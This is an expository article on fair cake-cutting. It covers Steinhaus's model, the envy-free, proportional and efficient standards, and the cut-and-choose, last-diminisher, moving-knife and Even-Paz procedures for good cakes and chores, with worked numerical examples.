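# Dividing a good cake and a bad cake: Steinhaus's model, envy-free division and the competitive rule

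## The cake, the measures and the standards of fairness

Fair cake-cutting is the problem of sharing one varied object among several people who disagree about what its parts are worth. The "cake" stands for anything that people can cut as finely as they please, such as a stretch of land or an evening of broadcast time. Two people can use an old method in which one cuts and the other chooses. The mathematical study of the problem began when the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked what three or more people should do. He took up the question in Lvov during the Second World War. Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach also worked on it, according to *Knaster*, a page in the MacTutor online archive of the history of mathematics. WhyDoMath, an educational site, dates Steinhaus's solution for three people to 1944. He published a four-page article, "The problem of fair division", in the journal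 *Econometrica* in January 1948.

Thirty years later Martin Gardner, the American writer on recreational mathematics, asked how to share out a list of chores on page 124 of his puzzle book *aha! Insight* (1978), as Su (1999) notes in *Rental Harmony*. Peterson and Su (2002), in *Four-Person Envy-Free Chore Division*, believe this was the first time the problem appeared in print. Steinhaus's cake is a good cake, which everyone wants more of, while Gardner's is a bad cake, or chore, which the group must share out in full even though everyone wants less of it.

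### The model

In its usual modern form, the cake is the interval from 0 to 1, and n people want parts of it or, if the cake is bad, want to avoid them. Each person has a measure v, a rule that assigns a number to any piece. Procaccia's handbook chapter *Cake Cutting Algorithms* (2016) puts three conditions on this measure. No piece has a negative value. The whole cake has the value 1. For any interval from x to y and any proportion λ between 0 and 1, there is a point z in the interval such that the part from x to z has exactly λ times the value of the whole interval. The measure must also be additive, meaning that v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B) if pieces A and B do not overlap. As Peterson and Su explain, cutting pieces apart or lumping them together neither creates nor destroys value.

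The condition about proportions ensures that a knife can divide a piece in any ratio of value. Suppose a cherry with no width accounted for half of the cake's value to somebody. Any piece containing the cherry would then be worth at least half the cake to her, so she could never get a piece with the cherry worth only a quarter. A measure without such points is called atomless. Kern, Neugebauer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Cutting a Cake Is Not Always a "Piece of Cake"* that, on the interval, people can cut in any proportion if and only if no single point has value. The function F(x) = v([0, x]), the value of everything to the left of x, connects the two conditions. As a knife slides from 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 1. If no point has value, F rises without jumps and so takes every value in between.

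If a procedure makes finitely many cuts, the pieces people may receive are finite collections of intervals. Since points have no value, it doesn't matter who gets the endpoints. Procedures that might cut for ever need more care. Kern and colleagues take the unit interval and remove the middle quarter, then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining part, and so on without end. The removed intervals have total length 1/2. What remains also has length 1/2 but contains no interval. For some other sets, no sensible notion of length exists. The usual remedy is to admit only the Borel sets, the family that results from starting with intervals and allowing complements and countable unions. Anyone dividing an actual object can ignore all this, because an additive, atomless measure on finite collections of intervals extends to the Borel sets in exactly one way.

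Most worked examples describe a measure by its density, the value per unit of length at each point. The value of a piece is then the area under the density over that piece. Assuming a density is slightly stronger than assuming atomlessness, and *Continuity Assumptions in Cake-Cutting* (Schilling and Stoyan, 2016) points out that some of the literature is careless about the difference. Its counterexample is a person whose F is Cantor's function, the "devil's staircase", which rises from 0 to 1 without a jump but increases only on a set of length zero. She can cut the cake in any proportion even though her measure has no density. Such a person is unlikely in practice, and a density is a safe assumption for land or hours of work.

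### Ann, Bob and a two-flavoured cake

In this example, the left half of the cake, from 0 to 1/2, is chocolate and the right half, from 1/2 to 1, is vanilla. Ann's density is 3/2 on the chocolate and 1/2 on the vanilla, while Bob's is 1/2 on the chocolate and 3/2 on the vanilla. Ann's total is 1/2 × 3/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, and Bob's is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, so both measures satisfy the convention that the whole cake has value 1.

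| Piece | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate half, 0 to 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Vanilla half, 1/2 to 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1/4 together with 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The piece in the fifth line, for instance, contains a quarter of the cake in each flavour, so Ann values it at 1/4 × 3/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The piece in the last line also has a quarter of the cake in each flavour, but in two separate slabs. Its value is the same, because a measure does not depend on whether a piece is connected.

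The numbers are shares of each person's own total. Ann and Bob both put 3/4 on their favourite half, but Bob may still get much less pleasure from the cake. The standards below don't depend on how much pleasure each person gets, because they compare a person's numbers only with that person's other numbers. If Ann doubled all of hers, the same divisions would meet each standard.

Since each person's density is constant on the chocolate part and on the vanilla part, the cake is equivalent to two divisible goods, an amount of chocolate and an amount of vanilla. Similarly, if a cake consists of finitely many stretches and everyone's density is constant on each, it is equivalent to a finite list of divisible goods, one for each stretch.

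### What linear preferences leave out

Economists say that a person with an additive measure has linear preferences. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) describes Steinhaus's model this way, with atomless measures representing the preferences. ("Manna" is the paper's word for whatever the group has to divide.) Assuming linear preferences is convenient, but the assumption is false in many real cases.

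An additive measure cannot describe complementarity, where two parts are worth more together than separately. For example, a dry field and a well might each be worth a tenth of an estate on their own but the whole estate together, while additivity would make them worth only a fifth together. The assumption also matters in *Two-player envy-free multi-cake division* (2009), which deals with people who face several cakes at once. If a person's view of one cake doesn't affect her view of another, the group can divide each cake separately, but if the views are linked, one cut in each cake may not be enough to keep two people from envying each other.

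Linear preferences also exclude a minimum useful size. A builder may have no use for a plot narrower than ten metres. If a hundred-metre frontage is cut into twenty strips of five metres, each strip is worth nothing to her, so by additivity the whole frontage would be worth nothing too. Under an additive measure, if twenty strips make up the cake, at least one must be worth 1/20 or more of the total. The same problem arises with broadcast time, since a station cannot do much with eleven seconds.

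Fatigue is the awkward case for a bad cake. The tenth hour of a shift is harder than the first, but an additive measure assigns the same burden to an hour of work whatever the worker has done before it.

Assuming that values are additive keeps the questionnaire short. With ten divisible items, a person reports ten numbers, whereas describing her value for every combination would mean considering 1,024 bundles even if nobody split an item. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point to the websites Spliddit and Adjusted Winner, where people spread 100 points over the things they have to divide and the site treats the points as additive values. The sites explain this to visitors, and tens of thousands of people have used them since 2014. That is decent evidence that people find the format bearable, but weaker evidence that it captures what they want, because visitors for whom some items are worth much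 more together may have gone elsewhere.

### Good cakes, bad cakes and the bin

Land is the standard good cake, for example when heirs or a divorcing couple divide it. Schilling and Stoyan add computing time on a shared machine and bandwidth on a network. As bad cakes, Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention house chores, job shifts, teaching loads, noxious facilities that a group of cities must place, and budget cuts that a manager must spread within a firm. Cleaning up after a party is another example. Land can also be a bad cake, as when people share the mowing of a lawn. Chores often come as separate tasks, but Peterson and Su argue that people can still treat them as a cake, since they can divide the lawn or the time spent mowing it.

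Some papers, including *Envy-free Chore Division for An Arbitrary Number of Agents* by Dehghani, Farhadi and colleagues, treat a bad cake as having negative value. It is easier to keep the numbers positive and call them costs. A cost measure obeys the same rules as a value measure, including a total of 1, and the only difference is that its owner wants the number to be small. If the two-flavoured cake is a floor to scrub, Ann's density of 3/2 on the left half now means she finds the left half three times as tiresome as the right.

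The other difference is that people may throw away part of a good cake but must divide all of a bad one. *Waste Makes Haste* (2015) studies procedures that leave some of a good cake undistributed so that they can finish in a bounded time. If people could do the same with a bad cake, they would all vote to throw the whole of it away, and there would be nothing to envy. But chores have to be done, and a hospital cannot leave the hours from three to five in the morning uncovered just because the nurses have found a division of the remaining hours that they all like.

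Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider turning a bad cake into a good one by handing out exemptions instead of work, and find that exemptions are subject to a limit that a good cake does not have. Suppose n people must clean a hall. Each square metre that one person cleans creates n − 1 exemptions, one for each of the others, and nobody can use more than one of them. One person can take all of a good cake. With two people there is only one exemption per square metre, so the limit has no effect. With three or more it does, and Peterson and Su (2009), in *N-person envy-free chore division*, warn that chore division is not simply the mirror image of cake-cutting.

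### Fair share, envy and efficiency

The oldest standard requires only that each person get her fair share. For a good cake, *Truthful Fair Division* (2010) states this as each of the n people receiving at least 1/n of the cake by her own measure. For a bad cake, each person must receive at most 1/n by her own measure. Much of the literature calls this standard "proportional". A person can check it by looking only at her own share.

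A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to her own. For a good cake, this means that each person values her share at least as highly as any other, and for a bad cake, that she dislikes her share no more than any other.

With additive measures, an envy-free division always gives everyone her fair share. Call the shares X₁, …, Xₙ and suppose that together they make up the whole cake. Take any person i with measure v. By additivity

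v(X₁) + v(X₂) + … + v(Xₙ) = 1.

If she envies nobody, none of the n terms on the left is larger than v(Xᵢ), the value of her own share. Their sum, which is 1, is therefore at most n × v(Xᵢ), so v(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n. For a bad cake, where v measures how bad a share is to her, none of the terms is smaller than v(Xᵢ), so their sum is at least n × v(Xᵢ) and v(Xᵢ) ≤ 1/n.

An envy-free division can give people less than their fair share if additivity fails or the shares don't make up the whole cake. In the estate example, additivity fails. If both heirs value the estate as described above, and one takes the field and the other takes the well, neither envies the other, yet each gets a tenth of the estate's value when a fair share is half. If the shares don't have to make up the whole cake, a group can throw away a good cake, and nobody will envy anybody because everyone has nothing.

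For two people with additive measures, fair share also implies envy-freeness, so the two standards are equivalent. If Ann's share is worth at least 1/2 to her, then by additivity Bob's share is worth at most 1/2 to her, so she does not envy him. The same argument applies to costs.

This no longer holds with three people. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Bob with a density of 1 everywhere, so that she cares only about length. Ann gets the piece from 0 to 2/9, Carol gets the piece from 2/9 to 7/9, and Bob gets the rest. Ann's piece is all chocolate and worth 2/9 × 3/2 = 1/3 to her. Bob's is all vanilla and worth 1/3 to him. Carol's is worth 5/9 to her, so everyone has a fair share. But Carol's piece contains 5/18 of chocolate and 5/18 of vanilla, which Ann values at 5/12 + 5/36 = 5/9. Ann therefore envies Carol, and by symmetry so does Bob. Ann's fair share ensures that she values the other two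 pieces at no more than 2/3 together, but it doesn't prevent one person from holding most of that.

A division of a bad cake can also give everyone a fair share and still leave someone envious. Suppose the three densities now measure costs, and Carol scrubs from 0 to 1/9, Bob from 1/9 to 4/9 and Ann from 4/9 to 1. Carol's cost is 1/9 and Bob's is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Ann's stretch includes a length of 1/18 from the half she dislikes and all of the other half, so it costs her 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3. By their own measures, no one does more than a fair share of 1/3. But Carol's strip would cost Ann only 1/9 × 3/2 = 1/6, so Ann would rather swap with her.

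Neither standard rules out another kind of waste, which comes from giving people the wrong parts. Suppose Ann and Bob alone share the good cake, and Ann gets the two slabs from the table, 0 to 1/4 and 1/2 to 3/4, while Bob gets the rest. Each values either share at exactly 1/2, so there is no envy. But if Ann took all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla, each would have 3/4. A division is efficient if no change could help someone without hurting someone else, so the division into slabs is not efficient. The division by flavour is efficient because each crumb goes to the person who values it more. The two values then sum to 3/2, the largest possible sum, so any gain for one has to come out of the other's share. For a bad cake with the same numbers, the reverse division is efficient: Ann takes the vanilla and Bob the chocolate, and each bears a burden of 1/4.

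An efficient division can still be unfair. Giving Ann the entire good cake is efficient, because Bob could gain only at her expense. Making her scrub the entire floor is also efficient, because Bob would have to scrub any part she didn't.

Finally, people sometimes want connected pieces, meaning that each share is a single interval. A measure gives a share the same value however many pieces it is in, so connectedness has to be required separately. It matters for land, because forty scattered strips make a poor farm whatever they add up to, and for shifts, because a worker would rather come in once. Requiring it can also rule out a good division. If the chocolate lay in two blocks at the ends of the cake with the vanilla between them, dividing by flavour would take two cuts and leave Ann with two separate pieces.

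### Asking people what they think

A procedure can't reasonably ask a person for her whole measure, because writing it down in full could take infinitely many numbers. The standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows only two kinds of query, each put to a single person. In the notation of the computer scientist Nisarg Shah, Evalᵢ(x, y) asks person i for the value of the interval from x to y, and Cutᵢ(x, α) asks her where to cut, starting from x, so that the piece up to the cut has the value α. For a bad cake, the queries are the same, with costs in place of values.

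The length of a procedure is the number of queries it needs, as a function of the number of people. This lets us compare methods regardless of how complicated anyone's tastes are, and roughly compare how demanding the standards are. If n people already hold connected pieces, n evaluations, one per person, are enough to check that everyone has a fair share. Checking for envy may take up to n², because each person has to evaluate every piece.

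Ann's density determines her answers. She values the piece from 1/4 to 3/4 at 1/2. To get a piece worth 1/2 starting from 0, she would cut at 1/3, because a third of the cake at a density of 3/2 is worth half her total. Bob, who prefers vanilla, would cut at 2/3.

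## Dividing a cake between two persons

Two people can divide a cake by cut and choose. One cuts it into two pieces, the other takes the piece he prefers, and the cutter gets the remaining piece. Delgosha and Gohari (2012), in *Information Theoretic Cutting of a Cake*, find the method in the story of Abram and Lot in the Hebrew Bible. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses it for licences to mine the deep seabed. The applicant must offer two areas of equal estimated commercial value, and the seabed authority picks the one it will reserve for its own use or for joint work with developing countries.

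### Why each person can secure half

Ann cuts a good cake and Bob chooses a piece. Her measure is atomless, so she can cut the cake into two pieces that are each worth 1/2 to her, and she gets 1/2 whichever one Bob leaves. Bob's values for the two pieces add up to 1, so however Ann cuts, at least one piece is worth 1/2 or more to him. For a bad cake, Ann cuts the work into two pieces that are each a burden of 1/2 to her, and Bob takes one that is a burden of at most 1/2 to him. With two people and additive measures, a person who gets a fair share does not envy the other.

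Neither of them can guarantee more than half. If Ann values one piece more than the other and Bob shares her tastes, he will take the better piece, leaving her less than half. If Ann happens to cut at the point that halves the cake for Bob, he gets half whichever piece he takes.

In the two-flavoured cake, Ann's density is 3/2 on the chocolate half and 1/2 on the vanilla half, and Bob's is the reverse. One query to Ann finds her cut at 1/3, and one query to Bob shows that he values the left piece at only 1/6. He therefore takes the right piece, from 1/3 to 1, which is worth 5/6 to him, and Ann gets a piece worth 1/2 to her. If the densities instead measure the work of scrubbing a floor, Ann cuts at the same place, but Bob takes the left piece, from 0 to 1/3, which is 1/6 of the work by his measure. Ann scrubs the rest, which is 1/2 of the work by hers.

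### What each role is worth

If Ann knows nothing about Bob, choosing is better than cutting. When she cuts, she gets exactly half, and he gets more than half unless he values the two pieces equally. If Bob had cut, he would have cut at 2/3, and Ann would have had 5/6.

*The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) studies a clause, closely related to cut and choose, that business partners use to end a partnership. One partner names a price, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The paper assumes that each partner has only vague beliefs about the other and judges a role by its worst-case expected payoff. By this measure, choosing is never worse than naming the price. If the partners know nothing about each other, the roles are equally good, because the chooser may get more than half but has no guarantee of it.

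Tossing a coin to decide who cuts would give Ann and Bob 2/3 each on average. A symmetric version of cut and choose needs no separate roles. Each person marks the point that divides the cake into two pieces of equal value to her, the cake is cut between the two marks, and each takes the piece that contains her mark. Ann marks 1/3 and Bob marks 2/3. If the cut is halfway between them, at 1/2, each gets 3/4. For a bad cake, each takes the piece without her mark and bears 1/4.

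If Ann knows Bob's measure, the advantage shifts from him to her. She can cut at 2/3 − ε for some tiny ε > 0. The right piece is then worth 1/2 + 3ε/2 to Bob, so he takes it, and Ann keeps the left piece, which is worth 5/6 − ε/2 to her. The same cut works on a bad cake. By Bob's measure, the left piece is slightly less than half of the chore, so he scrubs it. Ann scrubs the right piece, which is 1/6 + ε/2 of the chore by her measure.

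| Who cuts, and where | Ann, good cake | Bob, good cake | Ann, bad cake | Bob, bad cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, at 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ann, just left of 2/3 | nearly 5/6 | just over 1/2 | just over 1/6 | nearly 1/2 |
| Bob, at 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Both mark, knife at 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The second and third lines are almost the same for Ann. If she makes the single cut and knows Bob's preferences, she can do no better than cut at his midpoint, which is where an honest Bob would cut if he were the cutter. So as chooser, Ann gets almost the same share without any information as she would with full information as cutter.

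Cutting at Bob's midpoint is also risky. If Ann cuts just to the right of 2/3 by mistake, Bob takes the left piece and she drops from 5/6 to 1/6. Even if she cuts at 2/3 − ε, Bob could take the left piece out of spite, losing only 3ε while she loses about 2/3.

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob has the tastes described above with probability p, and otherwise shares her tastes. If she cuts just left of 2/3, she gets about 5/6 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so on average she gets 1/6 + 2p/3. This is more than the guaranteed 1/2 only if p is above 1/2. If Ann is cautious, she has little reason to give up the guarantee when p is only slightly above 1/2.

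### Waste, and what more cuts can do

Cut and choose divides the two-flavoured cake efficiently. After Ann cuts at 1/3, she holds only chocolate and Bob holds the rest. She would want three crumbs of vanilla for each crumb of chocolate, and he would give at most a third of a crumb, so no trade would benefit both.

The result of cut and choose depends on how the flavours are arranged. Suppose the chocolate is in two blocks, from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1, with the vanilla between them. Ann's and Bob's densities on each flavour are the same as before, but both now have their midpoint at 1/2. Whoever cuts, each gets half of each flavour, worth 1/2. If Ann took all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla, each would have 3/4, as under the competitive rule, so the result of cut and choose is inefficient.

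Knowing Bob's measure doesn't help Ann here if she can make only one cut. With two cuts, she can offer him the piece from 1/3 to 2/3, which is worth 1/2 to him and 1/6 to her, and keep the two ends, which are worth 5/6 to her. She would again need to add a sliver to his piece to make him prefer it. In *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, Brânzei and Phillips (2026) use a similar case, in which one person values the ends of a time interval and the other values the centre, to show that a cutter limited to one cut may have to give up valuable territory.

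Bob would lose nothing by telling Ann his tastes in this example, since he gets about 1/2 either way, but on the original cake he would lose a third of the cake by telling her. Delgosha and Gohari study what happens between these extremes, when the cutter can find out a limited amount about the chooser. They find cases in which a chooser who learns that the cutter already knows more than a certain amount becomes willing to tell her even more.

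### Cutting the same cake every day

People who share a classroom or a computer divide the same cake repeatedly, and the chooser's decisions reveal his tastes. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this game with one cut a day. If Bob always takes the piece he prefers, Ann can find his midpoint by repeated halving. On the original two-flavoured cake, she might start at 1/2. Bob takes the right piece, so his midpoint lies to the right of 1/2. The next day she cuts at 3/4 and he takes the left piece, so his midpoint lies between 1/2 and 3/4. On the third day she cuts at 5/8 and he takes the right piece. Ann's pieces on these three days are worth 3/4, 1/8 and 13/16 to her. After ten days she knows his midpoint to within 1/1024, and from then on she can cut just to the left of it, so that he takes the right piece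 and she keeps the left.

Brânzei and colleagues measure the cutter's success by her regret, the total amount by which she falls short of what she would have got had she known Bob's measure from the start. If Bob always takes his favourite piece, her regret over T days grows only like the logarithm of T. The search also works on a bad cake. If Bob scrubs the left piece, he considers it less than half the work, so his midpoint is to the right of the cut.

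Bob can defend himself by sometimes taking the piece he values less. When Ann cuts very near his midpoint, he loses almost nothing by doing this and she loses a lot. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 days. Bob can act as if his midpoint were about a hundredth of the cake closer to Ann's than it really is, on about a hundred of the days when she cuts between the false midpoint and the real one. Up to constant factors, he loses a hundredth of a cake each time, or about one cake in total, while Ann loses a fixed fraction of a cake each time, or about a hundred cakes in total. In general, Bob can limit his own losses to a fixed amount and still make Ann's regret grow like √T. That is a small part of T, so she still comes close to the informed cutter's share on average.

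To do better, Bob has to give up more. Brânzei and colleagues describe a strategy in which he mentally divides the cake into √T intervals of equal value to him. He treats each interval separately, alternating between the left and right pieces on the days when Ann cuts inside it. His average is then at least 1/2 − 1/√T, and hers is at most 1/2 plus a term that shrinks at the same rate. Ann has a strategy that holds Bob to about 1/2 in the long run while securing about 1/2 for herself. So either of them can prevent exploitation, but on the original cake an average of 1/2 each is well below the 3/4 each that they could have had.

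Delgosha and Gohari reach a different conclusion about Bob's best play. They study a repeated game with two items and tastes drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and they find an equilibrium in which Bob takes what he prefers from the start and has no reason to hide his tastes. The results are compatible because an equilibrium describes play in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, whereas Brânzei and colleagues ask what a player can enforce against any opponent.

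If Ann can make several cuts, she has more to gain but also more to learn. Brânzei and Phillips show that if Bob always takes his favourite piece and Ann makes a fixed number of cuts, two or more, her regret grows roughly like √T instead of log T. If she can divide the cake into any two pieces, her regret must grow at least as fast as T/(log T)², which is almost as fast as T. Each day she learns only which of the two pieces Bob prefers, and he has too many possible tastes for her to tell them apart that way.

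People are much less skilful than this. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) had 131 people divide eight cakes, seven times each, against computer players that always acted honestly. In cut and choose, the participants learned their opponents' tastes and used them to get more. But about 80% of them made at least one move that could only hurt them. For example, after seeing the opponent take the right piece, some cut further left the next time, so the opponent was bound to take the right piece again and leave them a smaller piece than before. Participants who did the cutting ended up envious in 7% of cases, and in 18% in the symmetric version. Attempts to outguess a real person, who might lie or retaliate, would probably go worse.

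### Turning a bad cake upside down

The good and bad cakes in the table are mirror images, so wherever Ann gets 5/6 of the good cake, she bears 1/6 of the bad one. This is because being spared part of a bad cake is a good. Gafni, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores via Copies*, quote Bogomolnaia and colleagues' example of a painful job that takes five hours, where working for two hours is the same as being exempt for three.

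With two people, the exemptions add up to one cake, so dividing them is the same as dividing a good cake. Suppose an envy-free division of the good cake gives A to Ann and B to Bob. Let the same measures represent the burden of scrubbing each piece, and swap the pieces, so that Ann scrubs B and Bob scrubs A. Ann valued A at least as highly as B, so scrubbing B is no more of a burden to her than scrubbing A, and she does not envy Bob. The same argument applies to him.

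The swap also preserves efficiency, since any change that reduced one person's work without adding to the other's would have improved the division of the good cake. The swap doesn't need additive measures. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) defines a person's preference over exemptions by her preference over the work that remains, and proves a version of the swap for two people dividing indivisible items at competitive prices. So two workers who tire as a shift goes on can also use the swap, if they compare exemptions by the work that would be left to them.

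With three people the swap can fail. Suppose Carol, whose density is 1 everywhere, joins Ann and Bob in dividing the two-flavoured cake. Ann gets the piece from 0 to 2/7, Carol the piece from 2/7 to 5/7, and Bob the rest.

| Piece | Ann | Carol | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 2/7 to 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| 5/7 to 1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |

This division of a good cake is envy-free, because nobody values another piece more than her own. But if the cake is a floor to be scrubbed, everyone considers the middle piece 3/7 of the work. Whoever gets it does more than a fair share of 1/3 and would rather have one of the ends, so no assignment of these three pieces is envy-free. If the cuts were at 1/3 and 2/3 instead, Ann and Bob could swap ends while Carol kept the middle, and nobody would be envious. So swapping the pieces of an envy-free division of a good cake can give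 an envy-free division of a bad one, but it doesn't always.

The failure occurs because, with three people, the exemptions add up to two cakes. Suppose the group divides these two cakes as if they were ordinary goods, using the division in the table twice. Ann then gets both exemptions from the left strip, Carol both from the middle and Bob both from the right. If every exemption counted, nobody would be envious, and Ann's would add up to 6/7. But her second exemption from the same strip is useless to her, so she has only 3/7. Bob and Carol have no exemption from the left strip, so both would have to scrub it.

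A bad cake can be divided among n people by handing out n − 1 exemptions from each part. If all of them are handed out and nobody gets two from the same part, exactly one person is left without an exemption from that part, and she does the work. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) uses this rule to turn a division of copied goods into a division of chores. Gafni and colleagues prove for indivisible items that the correspondence is exact for a range of fairness standards, provided that nobody holds two copies of the same good and that comparisons between two people leave out the goods they both hold. A bad cake for three or more people is therefore equivalent to a good cake in several copies with a limit on each person's share of every part, and a procedure for an ordinary good cake cannot enforce that limit.

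## Giving every person a fair share

If a group only wants everyone to have a fair share, three classic procedures for dividing a good cake also work for a bad one, with a small change in the rule about who takes each piece.

Steinhaus extended cut and choose to three people but not to four, according to *Cake-Division Procedures*, part of a Macmillan online textbook. He put the problem to his colleagues, and in the mid-1940s Banach and Knaster found the last-diminisher method, which works for any number of people.

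### The last diminisher

Suppose n people share a good cake.

1. The first person marks off a piece at the left end that is worth exactly 1/n of the whole cake to her.
2. The others look at the piece in turn. Anyone who values it at more than 1/n trims it on the right until it is worth exactly 1/n to him, and the trimmings go back to the rest of the cake. Anyone else passes.
3. The last person who trimmed the piece takes it and leaves. If nobody trimmed it, the first person takes it.
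4. The others repeat these steps on the rest, still aiming at 1/n of the original cake. When only one person remains, she takes whatever is left.

Whoever leaves with a piece values it at exactly 1/n. Everyone who stays values that piece at 1/n or less, because they either passed or trimmed it to 1/n, and later trimming only made it smaller. So after k people have left, each remaining person values the pieces taken at no more than k/n in total, and the remaining cake at (n − k)/n or more. When one person remains, k = n − 1, so she values the remaining cake at 1/n or more.

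In each round, everyone still present marks where a piece worth 1/n to them would end, and the person with the leftmost mark gets the piece. Each mark takes one cut query, so the first round takes n queries, the next n − 1, and the last round, with two people, takes 2. The total is n(n + 1)/2 − 1, or 35 queries for eight people.

On a bad cake, people enlarge the piece instead of trimming it. The first person marks off a piece that she considers 1/n of the total burden. Anyone who considers it less than 1/n may extend it until he considers it exactly 1/n, or until it includes everything left. The last person to mark or extend the piece takes it, so he bears at most 1/n of the burden by his own estimate. The others divide the rest in the same way. Everyone who stays thinks each piece taken is at least 1/n of the burden, so after k people have left, each remaining person considers the rest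 at most (n − k)/n. The last person therefore also bears at most 1/n.

Trimming would not work here. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have to scrub the two-flavoured floor, with the same densities as before. Ann counts the strip up to 2/9 as a third of the work, Carol the strip up to 1/3, and Bob the strip up to 5/9. If Ann took the strip up to 2/9, Bob and Carol would have to scrub the other 7/9 of the floor. Bob can scrub at most a length of 11/27 there without exceeding his fair share. That leaves Carol with 10/27, more than her fair share of 1/3, so no division of the rest could be fair to both of them.

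If they enlarge the piece, Bob takes the floor from 0 to 5/9. Ann thinks that everything to the right of 5/9 costs only 2/9, so she takes all of it and Carol does nothing. This division meets the fair-share standard, but Bob and Ann may not like it. The result is more even if, whenever k people remain, each of them marks a piece that she thinks costs 1/k of what is left. Since what is left costs her at most k/n, her piece costs her at most 1/n, and the proof still works. Ann and Carol would then each scrub half of the remaining strip, at a cost of 1/9 to Ann and 2/9 to Carol.

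### The moving knife

In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier replaced the trimming with a knife.

1. Someone moves a knife slowly across the good cake from left to right.
2. The first person to call "stop" takes everything to the left of the knife and leaves. If two people call at once, either may take it.
3. The knife moves on from where it stopped, and the others continue until one person remains. She takes the rest.

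A person can secure her fair share by calling when the piece is worth exactly 1/n to her. If she calls first, she gets 1/n. If someone else does, she values that piece at 1/n or less, so the proof for the last diminisher applies. If she calls too early, she gets less than 1/n, and if she waits too long, someone else may take a piece worth more than 1/n to her, and the rest may be too small to give her a fair share.

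The direction of the knife can change the shares a lot. On the good two-flavoured cake, Ann calls at 2/9 and Carol at 5/9, so each gets a piece worth 1/3 to her, and Bob gets the rest, worth 2/3 to him. If the knife moved from right to left, Bob and Carol would each get 1/3 and Ann would get 2/3.

On a bad cake, each person calls "stop" when she thinks the piece to the knife's left holds 1/n of the total burden. The knife keeps moving until everyone has called, and the last person to call takes the piece. The others think that this piece holds at least 1/n of the burden, so for each of them the rest holds at most (n − 1)/n. The same argument applies in each later round.

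With a moving knife, people must evaluate the piece at every moment, which no finite number of queries can reproduce. But asking each person to mark where they would stop the knife gives the same result. Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, count (n² + n)/2 queries for this version, one more than the total above because they also question the last person.

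### Halving the group

In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster procedure. It is simplest when the number of people is a power of two.

1. Everyone marks the point that divides the good cake into two parts of equal value to her.
2. Someone cuts the cake between the two middle marks. The people with marks to the left of the cut share the left part, and the others share the right part.
3. Each of the two groups repeats these steps with its own part, until everyone is alone with a piece.

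If Ann's mark is to the left of the cut, the left part contains everything up to her mark, so it is worth at least half the cake to her. The same holds for the right part if her mark is to the right. Each round therefore halves her group and leaves it with a part worth at least half as much to her as the previous one. After log₂ n rounds she is alone with a piece worth at least 1/n of the cake to her.

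If a group has an odd number of people, k, let m be the whole number just below k/2. Everyone marks the point where the left part has m/k of the value. The cut goes at the m-th mark from the left, and the m people with the leftmost marks take the left part.

Shah counts n log₂ n queries, since each person answers one cut query in each of log₂ n rounds. From the second round on, a person must also report what her part is worth before anyone can ask her to halve it, which adds a query that this count omits. A group of k people can avoid the extra query if each of them instead marks off a piece worth (k/2)/n of the original cake.

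| People | Last diminisher, queries | Halving, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 24 |
| 64 | 2,079 | 384 |
| 1,024 | 524,799 | 10,240 |

The extra query can be worth asking. Suppose two people with Ann's tastes and two with Bob's share the two-flavoured cake. Their marks are at 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so someone can cut at 1/2. The first pair halves the chocolate and the second pair halves the vanilla, so everyone gets a piece they value at 3/8 of the cake. Under the last diminisher, three of them would get exactly 1/4 and the fourth would get 7/12.

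On a bad cake, everyone marks the point that halves the cost, and the people with the rightmost marks take the left part. That part ends at or before each of their marks, so it costs each of them at most half. The others take the right part, which also costs each of them at most half. After log₂ n rounds, everyone bears at most 1/n. In a group of k people, with k odd, the cut goes at the m-th mark from the right, and the m people with the rightmost marks take the left part. If the four people above had to scrub the floor, those with Bob's tastes would scrub the left half and those with Ann's the right half, at a cost of 1/8 each.

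These guarantees hold for each honest person even if others lie, because the proof for each person uses only her own answers. Woeginger and Sgall, in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, explain how to handle the liars. If a liar's answers fit some measure, he gets a fair share by that measure and has no right to complain. If they contradict each other, the organiser can replace them with any consistent answers, and the honest people still get their fair shares.

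### Why nobody can do much better

For large groups, halving is about as good as possible. Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, prove that any procedure that doesn't rely on chance needs a number of queries at least proportional to n log n in the worst case. This holds even if a person's share can be made of many intervals, or if everyone is promised only a tenth of a fair share.

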